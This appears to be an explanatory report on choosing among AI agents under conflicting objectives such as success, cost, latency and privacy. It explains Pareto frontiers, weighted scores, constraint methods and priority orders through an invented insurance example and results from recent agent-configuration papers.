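# Choosing among AI agents when objectives conflict: weighted, constrained and Pareto selection

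## The choice a delegator faces

An AI agent is a software system, usually with a large language model at its core, that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. The delegator is the person, firm or other AI system that gives the agent a task, which may be part of the delegator's own. Delegators usually want several things at once. An insurer that uses an agent to handle claims wants correct settlements, low cost and quick answers, but it also wants to expose as few client files as possible to software that might leak them. The most accurate agent is often the most expensive, and the cheapest may fail too often to be useful. Engineers and economists have long studied such choices as multi-objective optimisation. With AI agents, the delegator decides both who does the task and how much that agent may see and do.

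### Who does the task, and with what authority

An apparently single agent is often a team of roles, such as a planner, a solver and a verifier, each of which can run on a different model. *Which Model for Which Role?* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) counts a complete assignment of models to roles as one option. Each role's output changes what the next role has to work with, so testing each model alone generally does not show how well the team will perform. Each added role multiplies the number of options, and the paper's largest test case had 1,681. In this report, a candidate is one option open to the delegator, whether a single agent or a complete assignment.

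Authority has at least two dimensions. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish autonomy, the extent to which an agent's designers let it act without the user, from agency, its capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends on its tools. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only call a calculator has much autonomy and little agency. They define levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that the level is a deliberate design decision, and developers can require even a very capable agent to ask before every action.

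Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adapt these five levels of autonomy and add five of agency. At the bottom of the agency scale, an agent only reasons over text that a person supplies. In the middle, it can search outside sources but change nothing, and at the top it can make payments and alter official records, which are hard to undo. For an insurer, an agent that drafts a settlement for a clerk to release and an agent that sends the money itself are therefore different candidates, even if the same model runs both. Five levels on each scale would give every model 25 configurations, but the law restricts some of them. Data protection rules limit what an agent may read, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk uses. Safin and Balta also argue that the two scales constrain each other, since an agent that acts alone has fewer people to catch its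 errors and should have less power to do damage. Their argument is qualitative, and they do not measure the relation.

Allianz delegates different amounts of authority for different small claims. In its German pet insurance, fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in 2025, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Its Project Nemo, described in Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, uses seven specialised agents for simple claims, from coverage checks to fraud detection, but a human makes the final payout decision.

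Delegators can cut authority more finely still. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on authorisation for agents, distinguishes full delegation, delegation limited to a subset of actions or data, delegation that holds only under stated conditions, and delegation that agents may pass on only a fixed number of times. Where the agent's output is a number, *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats authority as a continuous weight α between 0 and 1:

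executed decision = α × (AI recommendation) + (1 − α) × (reference recommendation)

If an agent proposes a payout of $800, the insurer's validated rule gives $600 and α is 0.25, the insurer pays $650. The formula doesn't obviously apply to permission to read a file, which the agent either has or lacks.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose deciding how much autonomy an agent gets as part of assigning the task. An agent that has not yet earned trust would face caps on the value of its transactions and mandatory oversight, while one with a good reputation would work with little intervention. An agent that delegates part of its task would pass on only the access needed for that part.

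Intermediate grants of this kind also seem close to what people want. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each judged nine of 45 scenarios, which ranged from travel booking to emotional support. In their free-text answers, respondents often wanted the agent to do much of the work while a person kept some involvement, oversight or the last word. Those who expected the agent to save them money wanted more automation. Worry about privacy was not associated with how much automation respondents wanted once the analysis controlled for other factors. These are stated wishes about imagined scenarios, and they do not show how much privacy anyone would trade for a given saving.

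### Objectives that conflict

Tomašev and colleagues treat this sort of trade-off as central to delegation. They write that a delegator rarely seeks to optimise a single metric, and that the best choice need not be the fastest, cheapest or most accurate agent. They name cost, uncertainty, privacy, quality and efficiency as competing objectives. Strong agents typically charge more and use more computing power, and saving on resources often means slower work. Choosing an agent with an established reputation lowers the risk of failure but costs more, and a delegator that minimises cost raises that risk. Privacy conflicts with performance because an agent often does best when it sees the full context, and techniques that hide data from it, such as obscuring details or computing on encrypted data, require considerable extra computation.

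*Privacy-R1* (2025) describes an agent that learns how much personal information to reveal when it delegates a query to other models. Its training reward combines task success with a penalty for leaked data, and the agent learned to distinguish personal details that it could replace from those the task required. Replacing the first kind protects privacy with little loss of quality, so the two objectives seriously conflict only over the details that a task needs.

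### Dominance and the frontier

A delegator can rule out some candidates before deciding what matters most. An objective is a quantity the delegator wants to be high or low. One candidate dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so the delegator has no reason based on those objectives to pick the other. The frontier, or Pareto set, consists of the candidates that no available candidate dominates.

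In symbols, let X be the set of candidates and f₁, …, fₖ the k objectives, with a minus sign in front of those the delegator wants low, so that higher is always better. Then x dominates y if

fᵢ(x) ≥ fᵢ(y) for every i from 1 to k, and fⱼ(x) > fⱼ(y) for at least one j,

and the frontier is

P = { x in X : no y in X dominates x }.

Xie and colleagues use the case of two objectives, with task quality to maximise and mean cost per query to minimise.

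The test uses only the order of the candidates on each objective. It doesn't weigh dollars against percentage points, and its result is the same whether costs are in dollars or euros. People who disagree about the value of privacy can all accept the test, provided they agree on the list of objectives and trust the measurements. Tomašev and colleagues adopt it as their standard. They say the delegator should seek a choice that no other attainable option dominates, and should repeat the comparison during the work in case re-allocating it to another agent would be better.

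### Five agents for one insurer

Suppose an insurer can give its claims to any of five agents. The agents and their figures are invented. Success is the share of claims an agent settles correctly. Records are the client files an agent must be able to read to do its work, so those files are at risk if it leaks data or an attacker takes it over.

| Agent | Success rate | Cost per claim | Client records it must be able to read |
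|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $1 | 200 |
| B | 68% | $4 | 200 |
| C | 90% | $6 | 2,000 |
| D | 94% | $12 | 2,000 |
| E | 66% | $5 | none |

Suppose the insurer first compares the agents only on success and cost. B dominates E because it settles more claims (68% against 66%) and charges less ($4 against $5), so the insurer can rule out E. The other four remain because success and cost both rise from A to B to C to D.

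All five agents are on the frontier once the number of client records they read is also counted. B no longer dominates E, because B reads 200 records and E reads none. The other agents also read records, so none of them dominates E either. A, B, C and D stay on the frontier for the same reasons as before. A charges the least, B and C each settle more claims than any other agent that charges as little, and D settles the most claims overall.

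Much of the selection therefore depends on which objectives are listed. With only success and records as objectives, the frontier would contain B, D and E; with only cost and records, it would contain A and E. A delegator that forgets to list an objective can discard the agent it would have wanted. A long list also has a drawback, because dominance becomes rare. If the objectives ranked the candidates independently and without ties, the chance that one given candidate dominates another would be 1 in 4 with two objectives, 1 in 8 with three and 1 in 32 with five.

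The costs in the table exclude the overhead of delegation, which for Tomašev and colleagues includes negotiation, drawing up the contract, verification and the delegator's own computation. For very small tasks, this overhead outweighs the savings. Suppose a clerk can settle a trivial claim in $1.50 worth of working time. Agent A charges $1, but contracting and checking add 80 cents, bringing the total to $1.80, so the insurer does better to keep the claim. Tomašev and colleagues describe a complexity floor, below which short, predictable tasks of little consequence may bypass the delegation procedure and be executed directly.

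An overhead that is the same for all five agents affects how they compare with doing the work directly, but not which agents dominate others. Unequal overheads can change which agents dominate. If checking cost $1.50 per claim for B and only 20 cents for E, B's total cost per claim would be $5.50 and E's $5.20, so B would no longer dominate E even on success and cost alone. Such differences are likely in practice, since a delegator spends less on monitoring an agent it has grounds to trust.

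### From a frontier to a decision

For claims above the floor, the insurer still has to choose among five agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* contains no rule for picking one point on the frontier. Tomašev and colleagues write that the optimal choice depends on the context and on the delegator's constraints and preferences. Their sample bid lists an estimated cost of $5 (in a digital currency pegged to the dollar), a duration of 300 seconds and a privacy guarantee, and their delegators proceed with the "most favourable bid". If one bid is cheaper and another more private, the paper doesn't specify which is more favourable. It comes closer to a rule in one sentence, where the delegator is to maximise the probability of success within strict constraints on context leakage and verification budgets. But Tomašev and colleagues do not explain how to set those constraints, or how this formula fits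 with the balance among cost, speed and accuracy that they ask for a few lines earlier.

Choosing a single winner takes more than finding the Pareto frontier. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compares agent configurations for software developers on accuracy, energy use and latency (the time a user waits). It finds the frontier for each combination of task and hardware, then uses an additional "balanced score" to report one best configuration. Selection tools handle this last step in different ways. Xie and colleagues describe AgentOpt as combining the objectives in a fixed weighted sum, and SCOPE as looking for the lowest cost above a quality threshold. Their own method recommends a set of frontier candidates and lets the user choose among them.

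There are four views on that last step, and each would require something different from the insurer. Supporters of a single weighted score would ask the insurer how many dollars another point of success is worth and how many it would pay to keep one more record closed. However, the frontier can include candidates, called unsupported, that no weighted sum will ever select. Those who put limits and priorities first would ask the insurer to state what it will not accept, such as any agent that reads more than 500 records, and which objective takes precedence among the agents that pass. Those who would find the frontier first ask for no values at the outset. They would have the insurer look at the available trades, such as four more points of success for $6 more per claim between C and D, and then choose. The fourth view is that some options cannot be ranked, in which case the insurer may have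 to accept that B is neither better than E, nor worse, nor exactly as good, and still find a defensible way to choose between them.

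## The case for one weighted score

An insurer that gives its claims to agent C rather than D saves $6 per claim but settles four fewer claims in every hundred correctly. This choice values each percentage point of success at no more than $1.50 per claim, even if nobody at the company has calculated it. C also costs $5 more per claim than A and settles 30 more claims in every hundred correctly, so choosing C over A values a point at no less than about 17 cents. Supporters of a single weighted score argue that every choice among agents implies an exchange rate of this kind, and that a delegator that doesn't state its rate still acts on one that nobody can check. They want the delegator to state the rate, apply it in every comparable decision and let others dispute it.

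Consistency matters because uneven rates waste money. Suppose the insurer has two offices with equal numbers of similar claims. Head office tells one to put quality first, so it uses D, and tells the other to cut costs, so it uses A. Together they settle 77% of claims correctly at an average cost of $6.50. If both used C, they would settle 90% correctly at $6. No agent dominates D or A on success and cost, so each office can defend its choice, yet the company does worse on both objectives than it could. The office using D pays an extra $1.50 per claim for each percentage point of success it gains over C, while the office using A could gain points for 17 cents each by switching to C.

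### The weighted sum

With the objectives f₁, …, fₖ written as before, a weighted sum gives candidate x the score

S(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x),

where the weights w₁, …, wₖ are fixed numbers, none of them negative. The delegator takes the candidate with the highest score. Only the ratios of the weights matter, because doubling all of them doubles every score and leaves the order alone. The ratio w₁/w₂ is an exchange rate: the number of units of objective 2 that would make up for the loss of one unit of objective 1.

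If every weight is greater than zero, no available candidate dominates the winner. The proof takes two lines:

1. Suppose x has the highest score but y dominates x, so that fᵢ(y) ≥ fᵢ(x) for every i and fⱼ(y) > fⱼ(x) for at least one j.
2. Multiplying each inequality by its positive weight and adding them all up gives S(y) > S(x), so x did not have the highest score after all.

The proof also covers the two offices. The company's score is the sum of its offices' scores, so if both offices use the same positive weights, no other pair of choices can dominate theirs. The proof fails when an objective has zero weight, because a candidate could be worse on that objective and still tie for first place.

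For the insurer's agents, compared on success and cost alone, the score can be written with a single weight:

score = success rate in points − λ × cost per claim in dollars

Here λ is the number of points the insurer would give up to save $1 per claim. Three values of λ produce three different tables of scores:

| Agent | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.5 | 58 | 53 |
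| B | 66 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 87 | 78 | 48 |
| D | 88 | 70 | 10 |
| E | 63.5 | 56 | 31 |

D beats C when 94 − 12λ > 90 − 6λ, which means λ is below about 0.67. C beats A when 90 − 6λ > 60 − λ, which means λ is below 6. So D wins when λ is below about 0.67, C wins between 0.67 and 6, and A wins above 6. E never wins because B dominates it on these two objectives. B never wins either, although no agent dominates it.

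The middle range is wide enough that an insurer unsure whether λ should be 1 or 5 doesn't have to decide, because C wins in both cases. The insurer may also be able to estimate λ from its accounts. If a wrong settlement costs it L dollars on average in appeals, rework and compensation, one more point of success saves L/100 dollars per claim, so λ is 100/L. D is then the best agent if L is more than $150, C if it is between about $17 and $150, and A if it is less. People in the company can use evidence to argue about L, which is harder to do with a general feeling that quality matters.

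The same method handles more objectives by adding a weight for each. To account for the number of client records an agent must be able to read, the insurer subtracts μ points per record. With λ fixed at 1, C wins if μ is below 0.011, B wins if it is between 0.011 and 0.015, and E wins if it is above 0.015. At that λ a point is worth $1, so the insurer would have to decide whether denying the agent access to one more record is worth more or less than about a cent per claim, a figure few insurers will have in their accounts.

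### When it is legitimate to add

The theory behind the view starts with two conditions on preferences. They are complete if, for any two candidates, the delegator either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever the delegator finds x at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, it also finds x at least as good as z. If the list of candidates is finite, these two conditions are enough for a single score to represent the preferences. Each candidate's score can be the number of candidates on the list that the delegator finds it at least as good as. The delegator then prefers x to y exactly when x has the higher score.

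The usual defence of transitivity is that a delegator with intransitive preferences is easy to exploit. A delegator that preferred D to C, C to A and A to D would pay a small fee for each switch and end up with the agent it started with. Completeness has no equally simple defence, and those who think some options cannot be ranked reject it.

A score that merely reproduces a ranking is not yet a weighted sum. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out what else is necessary in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the standard work on multi-attribute utility, which is the theory of how to score options that differ in several respects. They ask when a delegator can score each objective separately and add the results:

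v(x) = v₁(f₁(x)) + v₂(f₂(x)) + … + vₖ(fₖ(x))

The main condition is preferential independence, which means that how the delegator trades some objectives against each other does not depend on the levels of the rest. With three or more objectives, and some technical assumptions about continuity, it is enough for this to hold for every subset of them. Two objectives require a stronger condition. A weighted sum also requires each vᵢ to be linear, so that going from 60% to 61% success is worth exactly as much as going from 93% to 94%.

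Privacy can break the condition. Suppose a correct settlement is worth $200 to the insurer if the client's data stay private but only $100 if they leak, because a client whose data leak may leave even if the claim was handled well. D settles four percentage points more claims correctly than C and costs $6 more per claim. That improvement is worth $8 per claim without a leak, so the insurer should prefer D, but only $4 with a leak, so it should then prefer C. No additive score can reproduce this reversal, because a leak would change both agents' scores by the same amount and leave their order unchanged.

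Uncertain outcomes call for a stricter test, which Keeney and Raiffa call additive independence. Preferences may depend only on the odds for each separate objective, not on how the outcomes combine. Suppose one gamble has even odds of 94% success without a leak and 60% success with one, and a second has even odds of 94% with a leak and 60% without. Success and leaks are each equally likely in both, so an additive utility must rate the two gambles equally. But at this insurer's values, correct settlements are worth an average of $124 per claim in the first gamble and $107 in the second, so the insurer should strongly prefer the first.

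It can still use one number. If s is the success rate as a fraction and q is 1 when data leak and 0 when they don't, the formula

value = 200s − 100sq − cost

gives the right order in both situations. The middle term multiplies two objectives, so this is a non-linear utility and not a weighted sum. Keeney and Raiffa show that under a condition on how the delegator views gambles, weaker than additive independence, utility is either a sum or a particular kind of product, with only one extra constant to settle how strongly the objectives interact.

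The distinction matters because an argument against weighted sums may not apply to other single scores. The two-line proof holds for any utility that rises with every objective, so no candidate dominates the winner. A utility that drops steeply once the cost passes $4 would even choose B. The delegator loses simplicity, though. A weighted sum over success and cost gives it one rate to state and defend, while a non-linear utility implies a different rate at every point, which leaves an outsider much more to check.

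### AgentOpt and the price of a correct answer

Software for configuring AI agents has taken over the weighted sum almost unchanged. Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, present a Python package that searches for the best assignment of models to the roles in an agent workflow. They score an assignment c as

J(c) = performance − λ₁ × cost − λ₂ × latency,

with both weights zero or more. They leave the weights to the developer, on the grounds that the model provider can't know them. A start-up building a coding assistant may accept somewhat lower accuracy to save a lot of money, while a clinical system may put reliability above everything else. Hua and colleagues also give a more general version in which any utility function of the three quantities will do, and describe the two as equivalent. By Keeney and Raiffa's conditions they are not, since the weighted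 sum is a special case.

Hua and colleagues tested nine models on four benchmarks and ranked the results by accuracy alone, which amounts to setting the weights on cost and latency to zero. One of the benchmarks shows why the proof above requires positive weights. On 200 tasks that involve calling software tools over several turns, three models tied for first place at 70%. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $60.13 for the full run and took 42 seconds per task on average. Kimi K2.5 cost $3.85 and took 21 seconds, so it dominates Opus. Qwen3 Next was the cheapest at $1.90 but took 61 seconds. Accuracy alone can't separate the three, but any positive weight on cost or latency puts Kimi ahead of Opus. Hua and colleagues note the tie and point out that Qwen3 Next was 32 times cheaper than Opus.

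Their published figures are detailed enough to work out which exchange rates would favour which model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Opus answered four more questions correctly than Kimi and cost $1.34 more over the whole run. Each extra correct answer therefore cost about 34 cents. The same arithmetic for the other models gives four possible winners:

| Model | Correct answers out of 198 | Cost of the run | Best choice if a correct answer is worth |
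|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 148 | $2.47 | more than 34 cents |
| Kimi K2.5 | 144 | $1.13 | 10 to 34 cents |
| gpt-oss-120b | 135 | $0.19 | 0.3 to 10 cents |
| Ministral 3 8B | 73 | $0.007 | less than 0.3 cents |

For most professional uses, a correct answer to a hard science question is worth more than 34 cents, so a developer who accepts these measurements should probably pay for Opus. Someone screening millions of low-value items might not. The thresholds are less precise than they look, though, because Opus leads by only four questions out of 198. Another set of questions could easily change the 34-cent threshold or put Kimi ahead.

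A single score also makes it easier for engineers to search for the best agent. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, Hua and colleagues split the work between a planner and a solver, which gave 81 combinations of models. Running every combination on every question cost $51.90. Opus in both roles scored only 31.71%, because as planner it tended to answer from memory instead of passing the question to the solver, which had the search tools. The best combination, with the small Ministral 3 8B as planner and Opus as solver, scored 74.27%.

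To avoid testing everything, AgentOpt can treat the combinations like slot machines with unknown payouts. At each step it runs a few more questions on the combination with the highest value of

average score so far + √(a/n),

where n is the number of questions already run on that combination and a sets how much the search favours combinations it has barely tried. After a fifth of the possible evaluations, the combinations it found had an average accuracy of 73.54%, and the search had cost 76% less than testing everything. The procedure needs one number per combination, and a weighted sum would supply it, though the experiments used accuracy.

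That argument rests on convenience, and it is weaker than it used to be. All seven researchers who wrote the AgentOpt paper also worked on the later method of Xie and colleagues, which needs no weights at the outset. The later method still uses weighted sums internally. In a simplified model with no uncertainty, one half of the search ranks assignments by quality minus λ times cost, and the method lowers λ in steps to find more expensive assignments.

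### Equal weights for developer agents

The balanced score in *Engineering Sustainable Agents*, the October 2026 study of developer agents, has actual weights in it. The researchers took five tasks, such as writing code and detecting security flaws, and gave each to four set-ups: a plain query to a model, one agent, two agents and a team of four. They varied the model, the prompt and the machine, for a total of 1,840 runs. In each of the 15 pairings of a task with a machine, they scored the members of the frontier by

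score = ⅓ × [p + (1 − e) + (1 − t)],

where p, e and t are performance, energy and latency, each rescaled so that the lowest value on that frontier is 0 and the highest is 1.

The plain query won in 11 of the 15 pairings and the single agent in the other four. Teams of four used on average 6.36 times as much energy as plain queries and took 6.07 times as long. Only one of the 66 configurations on the 15 frontiers was a team of four. Teams of four had the best average result in detecting security flaws, with an F1 score of 55.4% against 49.7% for plain queries, but the difference was not statistically significant. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of real flaws found.) All the models were small enough to run locally, with at most 20 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

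With positive weights and fixed scales, the candidate with the highest score is on the frontier whether or not the frontier is found first. Finding it first matters here only because it determines which values become 0 and 1, and so how much a given saving in energy counts against a given loss of performance.

The equal weights also tend to count resource use more heavily than performance. Energy and latency were almost perfectly correlated (0.987 between their logarithms), so a slow configuration usually loses points for energy too. If the two matched exactly after rescaling, the score would give one third of the weight to performance and two thirds to what is in effect a single measure of resource use. That is right for a developer who minds both the wait and the electricity bill, but it double-counts resource use for one who only wants to avoid waste.

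This seems to have made a practical difference in log analysis, where the task was to find rare faults in system records. The winners on the two servers had F1 scores of 14.9% and 14.1%, but the winner on the workstation had 4.9%. Average F1 scores on the three machines were within one point of each other, so the machine itself had little effect on performance. The workstation's winner therefore probably ranked first because its savings in energy and time outweighed the loss of much of an already poor detection rate. A supporter of weighted scores can reply that the weights were wrong for the task, and that outsiders can notice this because the formula was published.

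### The dispute over scalar reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, have made a similar argument. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward could be enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. A system pursuing even a simple reward in a rich environment would have to learn perception, planning, language and whatever else helps it succeed. Their reward was scalar, meaning a single number at each step, and they argued that it could represent "weighted combinations of objectives" as well as different attitudes to risk. They treated methods with several separate rewards as solutions to special cases, and preferred the more general method of using a single reward.

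Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They accepted that reward may drive intelligence but denied that one number is sufficient. They argued that animals seem to have several drives that can't be reduced to a single measure. An artificial system trained on a fixed combination of objectives learns only what suits that combination, and may have to learn again when its users' priorities change. A system that keeps its objectives separate can adapt. They also thought a scalar reward too dangerous for very capable systems, because a large enough gain on one objective can always outweigh harm on another.

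The two sides were partly answering different questions. If the priorities are known, stay fixed and meet the conditions for a single score, Silver and colleagues are right that one number can express them. Vamplew and colleagues' point about changing priorities is strongest when the weights are used in training, because correcting them later requires more training. An insurer choosing among five finished agents can change λ and recalculate the scores in a minute. Vamplew and colleagues' worry about harm still applies fully to the insurer, because large enough savings can outweigh any number of exposed records in a weighted sum.

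Developers still train agents on weighted rewards. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions by searching for information, includes training runs in which the reward is the quality of the answer plus α times the progress of the search, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers set α at 0.25, so that a perfect answer always earns more than a worthless one, whatever progress either search made. Before training on the combined reward, they tried several values of α on 3,840 saved attempts and checked how often the progress bonus ranked an attempt with a worse answer above one with a better answer. They did not use the final test scores to choose the weight. This can still happen at 0.25. For example, an answer of quality 0.7 after a complete search earns 0.95, more than an answer of quality 0.8 after a search that made no progress.

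## The case for limits and priorities

Supporters of limits argue that people can often say what is unacceptable even when they cannot say what a unit of an objective is worth. An insurer may not know how much it is worth to keep one more client record closed to an agent, yet be sure that no agent should be able to read more than 500. Such limits are often already set by a statute, a contract or a fixed budget. Supporters would have the delegator write the limits down first and optimise only among the agents that meet them.

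They also argue that an agent cannot make up for breaking a limit by doing better on other measures. Suppose the insurer scores each agent by its success rate in points, minus its cost in dollars, minus 0.012 points per client file it reads. B scores 61.6 and C scores 60, so B gets the claims. If C's provider then cuts its price from $6 to $4 per claim, C scores 62 and gets the claims instead, although it reads 1,800 more files than B. A supporter of weighted scores would say that the formula worked as intended. But if the insurer meant that no agent should ever read 2,000 files, the formula left out that rule, and a limit of 500 would have excluded C at any price.

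Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for using limits when training neural networks. Developers often turn a requirement into a penalty with a fixed weight and add it to the quantity that training minimises. The weight doesn't specify the level the system must reach. A language model that should give no unsafe answers may end up giving a few because that makes it slightly more helpful, though nobody decided to allow it. Lowering the weight relaxes the requirement, just as loosening a limit does, but it can look like routine tuning. A limit is stated in the units of the quantity it restricts, so outsiders can check whether the finished system meets it, and anyone who relaxes it has to change a visible number. Ramirez and colleagues apply the argument only to non-negotiable requirements and accept that weights may suit soft preferences better.

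They also point out that finding the right weight can take many training runs. In one example, a network had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero, and it took seven full training runs to find a weight that met this requirement without overshooting it. A method that enforces the limit directly can do this in one run, because it raises the weight during training while the network breaks the limit and lowers it when there is room to spare. Needing fewer runs helps developers who train agents, but not an insurer choosing among finished ones.

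### Optimising one objective within limits

The standard procedure is the ε-constraint method. The delegator picks one objective to optimise and sets a limit on each of the others:

maximise f₁(x) subject to fᵢ(x) ≥ εᵢ for every i from 2 to k.

Cost carries a minus sign as before, so a cap of $5 means that minus the cost must be at least −5. If the insurer maximises success and caps only the cost, the cap decides which agent it gets:

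| Cap on cost per claim | Agent chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| below $1 | none | – |
| $1 to $3.99 | A | 60% |
| $4 to $5.99 | B | 68% |
| $6 to $11.99 | C | 90% |
| $12 or more | D | 94% |

The insurer chooses B with a cap of $5 and C with a cap of $6, and C settles 22 more claims per hundred correctly. No weighted sum of success and cost selected B, but a range of caps does. The method can select any candidate x on the frontier if each limit is set at the level x attains. Any qualifying candidate that beat x on f₁ would then be at least as good on every other objective, so it would dominate x, which is impossible if x is on the frontier.

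The reverse doesn't hold, because an optimum under limits can be dominated when candidates tie. In AgentOpt's tool-calling test, a developer who asked for the highest accuracy at no more than $70 could receive Claude Opus 4.6, even though Kimi K2.5 was equally accurate, cheaper and faster. The delegator can prevent this by taking all the candidates that meet the limits and attain the best value of f₁, then choosing the one with the highest weighted sum of the other objectives, using any positive weights. Any candidate that dominated this one would also meet the limits and attain the best value of f₁, so the earlier proof for weighted sums rules it out.

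*SCOPE* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to data-processing workflows in which each module can run on a different model. The system, also called SCOPE, minimises average cost while keeping average quality above a threshold set relative to a reference. In the experiments, the reference used the most expensive model, GPT-5.2, in every module, and the chosen assignment's quality could be at most 1% lower than the reference's. With 23 candidate models and up to five modules, there were as many as 6.4 million possible assignments.

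SCOPE keeps lower and upper confidence bounds on the cost and quality of each assignment. It picks the assignment that could be cheapest among those that might still meet the quality threshold, then runs it one query at a time. It drops the assignment as soon as the bounds show that it fails the threshold or cannot beat the best one found so far, and accepts it only when the bounds place its quality above the threshold. On a task that involved filling gaps in a table, SCOPE dropped 79% of the assignments it tried within 40 queries each. On fresh data, the assignments it chose cost 2% to 5% as much as the reference and were more accurate on all three tasks. Their accuracy in translating questions into database queries was 41%, compared with 34% for the reference.

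### What a limit costs

Every limit has what economists call a shadow price, which is the gain on the optimised objective from relaxing the limit by one unit. Raising the insurer's cap from $5 to $6 increases success by 22 points. Raising it from $6 to $7 gains nothing, and the next improvement is four points at $12. When there are few candidates, the shadow price can change sharply from one unit to the next, so the whole step to the next candidate is more informative.

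C costs $2 more than B, so an insurer that insists on the $5 cap turns down extra percentage points of success at about 9 cents each. If a wrong settlement costs it $150 on average, each point is worth $1.50, and the cap is inconsistent with the insurer's own figures. The cap may still be right if the insurer doesn't have the money to spend more. But it should know what it is giving up, and the implied price is the most direct way to find out. Limits can also waste money as uneven weights do. Requiring 92% success in one office and setting a $3 cap in the other would bring back the wasteful pairing of D and A.

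On a task of converting data between formats, the assignment SCOPE chose got 39% of the fresh queries right at 0.022 cents per query. Plain random search found an assignment that got 51% right at 0.050 cents. The second assignment is better for anyone who values a correct answer at more than about a quarter of a cent. SCOPE still followed its rule, which gives no credit for quality above the threshold.

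Implied prices also depend on the other limits. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On Time, Within Budget*, study workflows that must finish within both a budget and a deadline. A user who wants a paper polished within eight hours for $100, they argue, gets little help from a frontier of average performance, cost and speed. Their planner, MCPP, maximises

Pr(the workflow finishes by the deadline and costs no more than the budget).

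At each step, the planner takes into account which subtasks are ready, how much money and time remain, and roughly how likely each model is to solve each subtask. It can run several attempts in parallel. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 30% of the time therefore has a 76% chance of at least one success in four attempts, but the budget must cover all four. MCPP simulates the rest of the workflow for many possible next moves, makes the move with the best chance of finishing in time and within budget, and plans again based on the result.

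Wang and colleagues tested it on 103 workflows for writing formal proofs and 462 for writing code, by simulation from recorded attempts. At every budget it finished more workflows than either an even split of the budget or a fixed rule for retrying. The proof workflows had these completion rates:

| Budget | 15-minute deadline | 120-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 64.5% | 64.6% |
| $1 | 82.8% | 86.6% |
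| $20 | 84.7% | 96.4% |

With a budget of five cents, another 105 minutes add almost nothing, because the money runs out first. With $20, they add nearly 12 points. Raising the budget from $1 to $20 adds 1.9 points under the short deadline and 9.8 under the long one. Even under the long deadline, each of those extra points costs about $1.94 of budget, compared with about 4 cents per point when the budget rises from five cents to $1. A user who sees such a table can set both limits far more sensibly than one who has to choose them without it.

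The planner used good estimates of each model's success rate, which a real delegator may not have. When Wang and colleagues added heavy noise to those estimates, the completion rate fell by at most about six percentage points.

### Average, per-task and probabilistic limits

"At most $5 per claim" can mean at least three things. If C is the cost of a claim, the insurer might require

- an average within the limit: E[C] ≤ 5;
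- every claim within the limit: C ≤ 5 each time;
- a small chance of a breach: Pr(C > 5) ≤ δ, for some small δ such as 0.1.

Suppose four in five of agent B's claims cost $2 and one in five costs $12, for an average of $4. B meets the limit if it applies to the average, but not if it applies to each claim individually. If the insurer allows some claims to exceed $5, B fails when the allowance is one claim in ten and passes when it is one in four.

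The insurer can enforce a per-claim cap by cutting B off once it has spent $5. But this leaves the expensive claims unfinished, so B's success rate could fall from 68% to as low as 48%. Access to records is easier to limit strictly, since the agent can't read a file it has no permission to open. A minimum success rate of 80%, however, only makes sense as an average or a probability, because any single claim is either settled correctly or not.

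*VineLM* (Pagonas, Lou and colleagues, 2026) chooses a model for each step of a workflow, typically looking for the highest accuracy within a cost or latency limit. It discounts the cost of later steps by the chance of reaching them, because budgets usually apply to averages, but counts their expected latency in full, because a user waits for one particular answer. For example, if one request in five needs a five-second repair step, that step adds one second on average but five seconds to each request that needs it.

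One of VineLM's test workflows turned questions into database queries, with one step to write the query and up to two to repair it. With eight models available at each step, there were 584 possible paths. VineLM estimates the accuracy, cost and latency of each path in advance, then searches the remaining paths again after every step based on the time left. In a maths task with a 15-second limit, the second step ran long, and the original plan would have taken 16.7 seconds. Switching the last step to a faster model reduced the total to 14.1 seconds.

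Pagonas and colleagues compared VineLM with the approach of an earlier system, Murakkab, which fixes one model per stage before a request starts. VineLM was up to 18% more accurate at the same budget per request, and replanning cut breaches of the latency limit by up to 85%. Some breaches remained because the latency figures VineLM plans with are estimates. Loosening the limit didn't always reduce breaches, because VineLM used the extra time on slower, more accurate paths and ended up close to the limit again. A delegator that gives an optimiser a limit should therefore expect it to operate near that limit.

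The other two systems use different kinds of limits. MCPP applies a budget and a deadline to each run and counts any breach as a failure. SCOPE applies a threshold to average quality over a set of queries. It also has a parameter δ, set at 1 in 10,000, which is the accepted chance that its confidence bounds on the averages are wrong. δ does not limit how often individual queries go badly.

### Priority orders and goals

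A delegator has to supply even less for a priority order than for a limit. A priority order ranks the objectives, compares candidates on the most important one, and uses the next only to break ties. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter.

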